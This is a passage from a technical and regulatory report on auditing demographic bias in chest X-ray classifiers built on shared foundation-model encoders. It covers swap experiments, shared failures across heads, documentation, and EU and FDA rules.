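For each attribute, the auditor next decides how large an effect counts as reliance, then runs the stress test with a control head. Reliance is not necessarily a fault, because the attribute may be real evidence of disease. A negative result may not hold for a head trained at another site, where the attribute and the diagnosis may be more strongly linked.

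### Swapping one layer at a time

The next step is to change one part of the system, keep everything else the same and measure the disparity again on the same patients.

| Change | If the gap shrinks | If the gap stays |
|---|---|---|
| Rebalance the head's training data, with the same encoder | The head had probably learned a link between group and diagnosis | The cause is more likely the embedding, the images or the labels |
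| Use another encoder, with the same head recipe | The original embedding probably contributed | Both encoders share the weakness, or the cause lies elsewhere |
| Train a network end to end on the same patients | The images probably contain information that the embedding lacks | The images, labels or mix of patients are more likely causes |

A head recipe consists of the type of head, its training patients and the method for choosing its settings. The head's weights cannot stay the same from one encoder to another, because each encoder arranges information differently. Rebalancing should equalise the sizes of the combinations of group and diagnosis, not just the sizes of the groups.

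In an invented example, a classifier misses a larger share of pneumonia cases in women than in men. The developer tests two encoders, each with the original and with rebalanced training data.

| Gap in missed cases | Original data | Rebalanced data |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder 1 | 12 points | 5 points |
| Encoder 2 | 9 points | 1 point |

Rebalancing removes 7 or 8 points of the gap, and changing the encoder removes 3 or 4. Most of the original gap therefore came from the head's training data, and a smaller part came from encoder 1. If encoder 2 had shown a gap of only 1 point with the original data too, a more likely explanation would be that encoder 1 supplied a shortcut that encoder 2 did not. An auditor who tested only one of the two changes could not tell these cases apart.

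Differences of a few points can still be chance. With 1,090 sick patients per group, the margin of error for a single gap is about 3.5 points. Comparing two systems on the same patients reduces the noise, because both tend to miss the difficult cases. If ρ is the correlation between their errors,

variance of the change in the gap = 2(1 − ρ) × variance of one gap,

assuming that both systems are about equally accurate. A correlation of 0.7 gives a margin of about 2.7 points for the change. Training each head several times, from different random starting points, shows how much variation comes from training itself.

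The auditor should also look at each group's own error rate after every swap, in case the gap shrank only through levelling down.

Two more comparisons make the results easier to interpret. If an encoder with random weights produces the same gap, as it did for race in Lotfinia and colleagues' study, pretraining is an unlikely cause. A fine-tuned copy of the same encoder is a better comparison than an unrelated network trained end to end, because it differs from the frozen system only in the fine-tuning.

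If no swap narrows the gap, radiologists can re-read a random sample of images from each group without seeing the classifier's output. This helps distinguish label errors from images that are harder to read in one group, though the radiologists may tend to make the same mistakes as whoever wrote the original reports.

### Who can run which test

The necessary information is usually spread across several organisations.

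| Party | Can usually see | Can test | Often lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder developer | Weights and pretraining data | What the embedding encodes, the effect of fine-tuning, and a few example heads | The finished classifiers, their thresholds and their patients |
| Head developer | Embeddings, labels and the head | Disparities, reliance and most swaps | The pretraining data, and sometimes the encoder's weights |
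| Hospital | Its patients, their scores and what happened to them | Disparities at the threshold in use | The embeddings and the head's weights |

A hospital that receives only scores can still make the most important measurement. It can also reweight its patients to see whether the classifier gets worse when the link between group and diagnosis weakens. But it cannot train a control head, so it needs help from the head's developer to tell how much of the decline comes from reliance on that link and how much from harder cases.

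If an interface returns only embeddings, the head developer can still run probes, remove attributes, train new heads and compare encoders, but cannot fine-tune the encoder or compare frozen and unfrozen versions. If it returns only one embedding per image, the developer also cannot build heads that use patch tokens or earlier layers. The documentation card *Chest Radiography Foundation Model (as studied for bias)* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2025) lists the consequences for CXR Foundation as it stood in 2023. The auditors could not try corrections that require unfreezing, and they knew too little about the pretraining to determine exactly where the biases came from.

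The encoder's developer cannot finish the audit alone because it does not know which diseases others will train heads to detect, how common those diseases will be, or where a clinic will set its threshold.

### Why a clean result does not carry over

As the theory section showed, the average gap between two groups' scores depends on the head's weights as well as on the embeddings. Heads for different diseases have different weights, so one head can have no gap while another on the same encoder has a large one. An auditor can find out which attributes an encoder encodes, but cannot tell from that whether a head built on it later will have a gap. For the same reason, the results of auditing a pneumonia head do not apply to a pneumothorax head.

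The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has suggested a similar principle for devices that use generative AI. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an analysis by the consultancy Innolitics, quotes the agency as wanting to evaluate the final device "and not the foundation model standing alone".

Updating the encoder reopens every audit. If the new version changes a patient's embedding from *h* to *h*′, an existing linear head's logit changes by

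*w*·(*h*′ − *h*).

The average change can differ between groups, and it differs between heads because each has its own *w*. One update could narrow a gap for pneumonia and widen one for pneumothorax. Retraining the heads does not avoid the problem, because a retrained head may rely on different features. The auditor can first repeat the measurements on a stored set of test images, then investigate any gap that has grown.

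A developer who uses an encoder through an interface may not know that it has changed. As a safeguard, the developer can store the embeddings of a few hundred fixed X-rays and send the same images through the interface at regular intervals. Any systematic change in the embeddings then reveals a new version. In 2024, Innolitics proposed a similar check to FDA, a nightly performance test to catch a cloud provider changing a model without notice. In its paper, FDA now asks how manufacturers should handle changes that the model's developer initiates.

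### When several tools miss the same patients

Hospitals often rely on one check to catch what another misses. This works less well if both checks use the same encoder, because an image the encoder represents poorly is a problem for every classifier head built on it.

Suppose a patient has three conditions and a separate head looks for each. Each head misses 20% of cases. If their errors are independent, all three miss 0.8% of such patients. Now suppose that the encoder represents 10% of patients poorly, and each head misses 65% of cases among them but only 15% among everyone else. Each head still misses 20% overall, but all three now fail together in

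0.1 × 0.65³ + 0.9 × 0.15³ = 3.1%

of patients, almost four times as many. If the poorly represented patients mostly belong to one group, that group bears most of the additional failures, and separate audits of the three heads would understate the harm.

There is little direct evidence in medicine that several heads fail on the same people. The audits described earlier mostly report error rates for one finding at a time, so they can't show this overlap. Changing the encoder may not prevent shared failures, because all eight frozen encoders in Li and colleagues' study had the same weakness on small collapsed lungs without a chest tube.

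A developer with several heads on one encoder can check for shared failures by measuring how often all the heads err on the same patient, then dividing that rate by the product of their separate error rates. False alarms are the easiest to check first, because every head can raise one on a healthy patient, whereas few patients have several diseases that the heads could all miss. A ratio well above 1 in one group would be a warning, although difficult images can also cause joint errors when the encoders are unrelated.

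### Products on the market and their documentation

Some cleared products already build on foundation models. According to Innolitics' *Foundation Models in AI SaMD* (software as a medical device), in December 2024 Aidoc received clearance for a tool that flags rib fractures. Aidoc later announced it as the first clearance derived from its CARE1 foundation model. Further clearances followed, including tools in early 2026 that cover up to 11 conditions in one workflow. Shared failures could matter here if the tools share an encoder.

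It is not clear from this account whether the encoders in these products are frozen, and Innolitics notes that regulatory language often obscures the use of foundation models. A hospital may therefore have to ask the manufacturer which encoder a product uses and whether other products in the hospital use it too.

Model cards, short documents describing a model, are meant to help with such questions. The card for CXR Foundation cited above gives the source of most of the pretraining images, how the auditors set the threshold and which uses are out of scope. It recommends a full subgroup analysis before any clinical use but contains no error rates by group, so a developer building a head on the encoder would have to look for those in the original study. The auditors wrote the card two years after their paper, so it is not an example of disclosure by the encoder's developer.

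An encoder card could report error rates for a few example heads, along with the threshold and the number of sick patients in each group, since it cannot cover heads that do not exist yet. It could also state how users will learn about a new version. The British government's principles, *Transparency for machine learning enabled medical devices*, call more generally for manufacturers to describe the training and testing data, and mention bias management as useful information.

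### European rules

The EU's AI Act classifies an AI medical device as high-risk if an outside body has to assess it before it goes on sale. The European Parliament had proposed applying the high-risk requirements to medical devices only through the existing device rules, but the final compromise kept both sets of law in force, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*.

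The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment of July 2026, requires stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, to comply from December 2, 2027. Medical devices must comply from August 2, 2028.

From then on, Article 10 of the Act will require the provider, usually the company that sells the finished system, to look for biases in its data that could harm health or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take measures against them. The training and test data must also be sufficiently representative of the people the system will be used on. Article 10 does not specify to what extent these requirements apply to the pretraining data of an encoder that another company developed.

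Article 25(4) requires a company that supplies a model or another component for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the provider on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) explains that the requirement covers any third party whose tools or models go into the system. The July amendment made breaches punishable by fines.

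The duty does not cover publicly available components under a free and open-source licence, unless they are general-purpose AI models. Whether an encoder for a single kind of medical image counts as one is debatable. If it does not, the developer of a classifier head who downloads an openly licensed encoder has no right under this article to information about its pretraining data.

The amendment also affects who may use data on race for an audit. European data protection law gives data on race and ethnicity special protection that it does not give to data on sex or age. The new Article 4a allows providers of high-risk systems to process this specially protected data when doing so is strictly necessary to find and correct bias and other data would not be sufficient. It extends the same permission to developers of other models and to organisations that use high-risk systems, so it can cover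 the encoder's developer and the hospital.

Two of its conditions make a layered audit harder. The parties may not pass the protected data to one another, so a hospital cannot use this permission to send its patients' race to the head's developer. The hospital would have to calculate the error rates itself and share only the results. Whoever holds the data must also delete it after correcting the bias. If an encoder update later makes another audit necessary, they may need to collect the data again, unless they lawfully hold it for another purpose.

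The duties may still change before 2028. By August 2, 2027, the European Commission must specify which duties it will limit where product law, including medical device law, already gives equivalent protection. Devices on sale before August 2028 are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, and replacing an encoder could well count as such a change.

### American rules

FDA's main guidance on AI devices is still a draft, published in January 2025. On October 1, 2026, the agency listed the final version among its top priorities for the following 12 months, as Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. In the draft, FDA recommends describing the demographic characteristics of the development and test data, according to MedTech Dive, and suggests model cards as a format. It also refers to sensitivity, specificity and subgroup analysis,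 according to Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*. But the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the draft does not directly address the use of third-party foundation models.

In August 2026, FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* addressed this subject, but only for generative AI. It is a discussion paper, neither draft nor final guidance. It does not directly cover a frozen encoder with a head that outputs a probability, because that system is not generative, but many of the same problems arise.

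One idea that would suit layered systems is for the developer of a foundation model to voluntarily give FDA a confidential file on the model's architecture, training data, known failures, subgroup performance and plans for updates. Device makers could then refer to the file in their own applications. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) stresses that such a file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and that the device maker would still have to show that the finished product is safe and effective.

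The file would help FDA's reviewers more than it would help head developers, who could cite it without seeing its contents. FDA asks what would make the file useful when model developers have little incentive to disclose anything. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the discussion paper drew more than 500 comments.

FDA's final guidance on planned changes, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers plans that a manufacturer submits along with a device. Once FDA authorises a plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application for each (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). A manufacturer could try to include encoder updates in its plan, with a commitment to repeat the subgroup measurements and a limit on how far any gap may grow. This would be difficult if another company decides what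 each update contains.

Under the 2024 anti-discrimination rule described in the previous section, hospitals themselves must try to identify tools with input variables that measure attributes such as race, sex or age. But the only input to a classifier on a frozen encoder may be an X-ray, which does not measure race or sex even though both can be inferred from the embedding. On a narrow reading, a hospital would not have to identify such a tool, but the rule's general ban on discriminating through decision tools would still apply.
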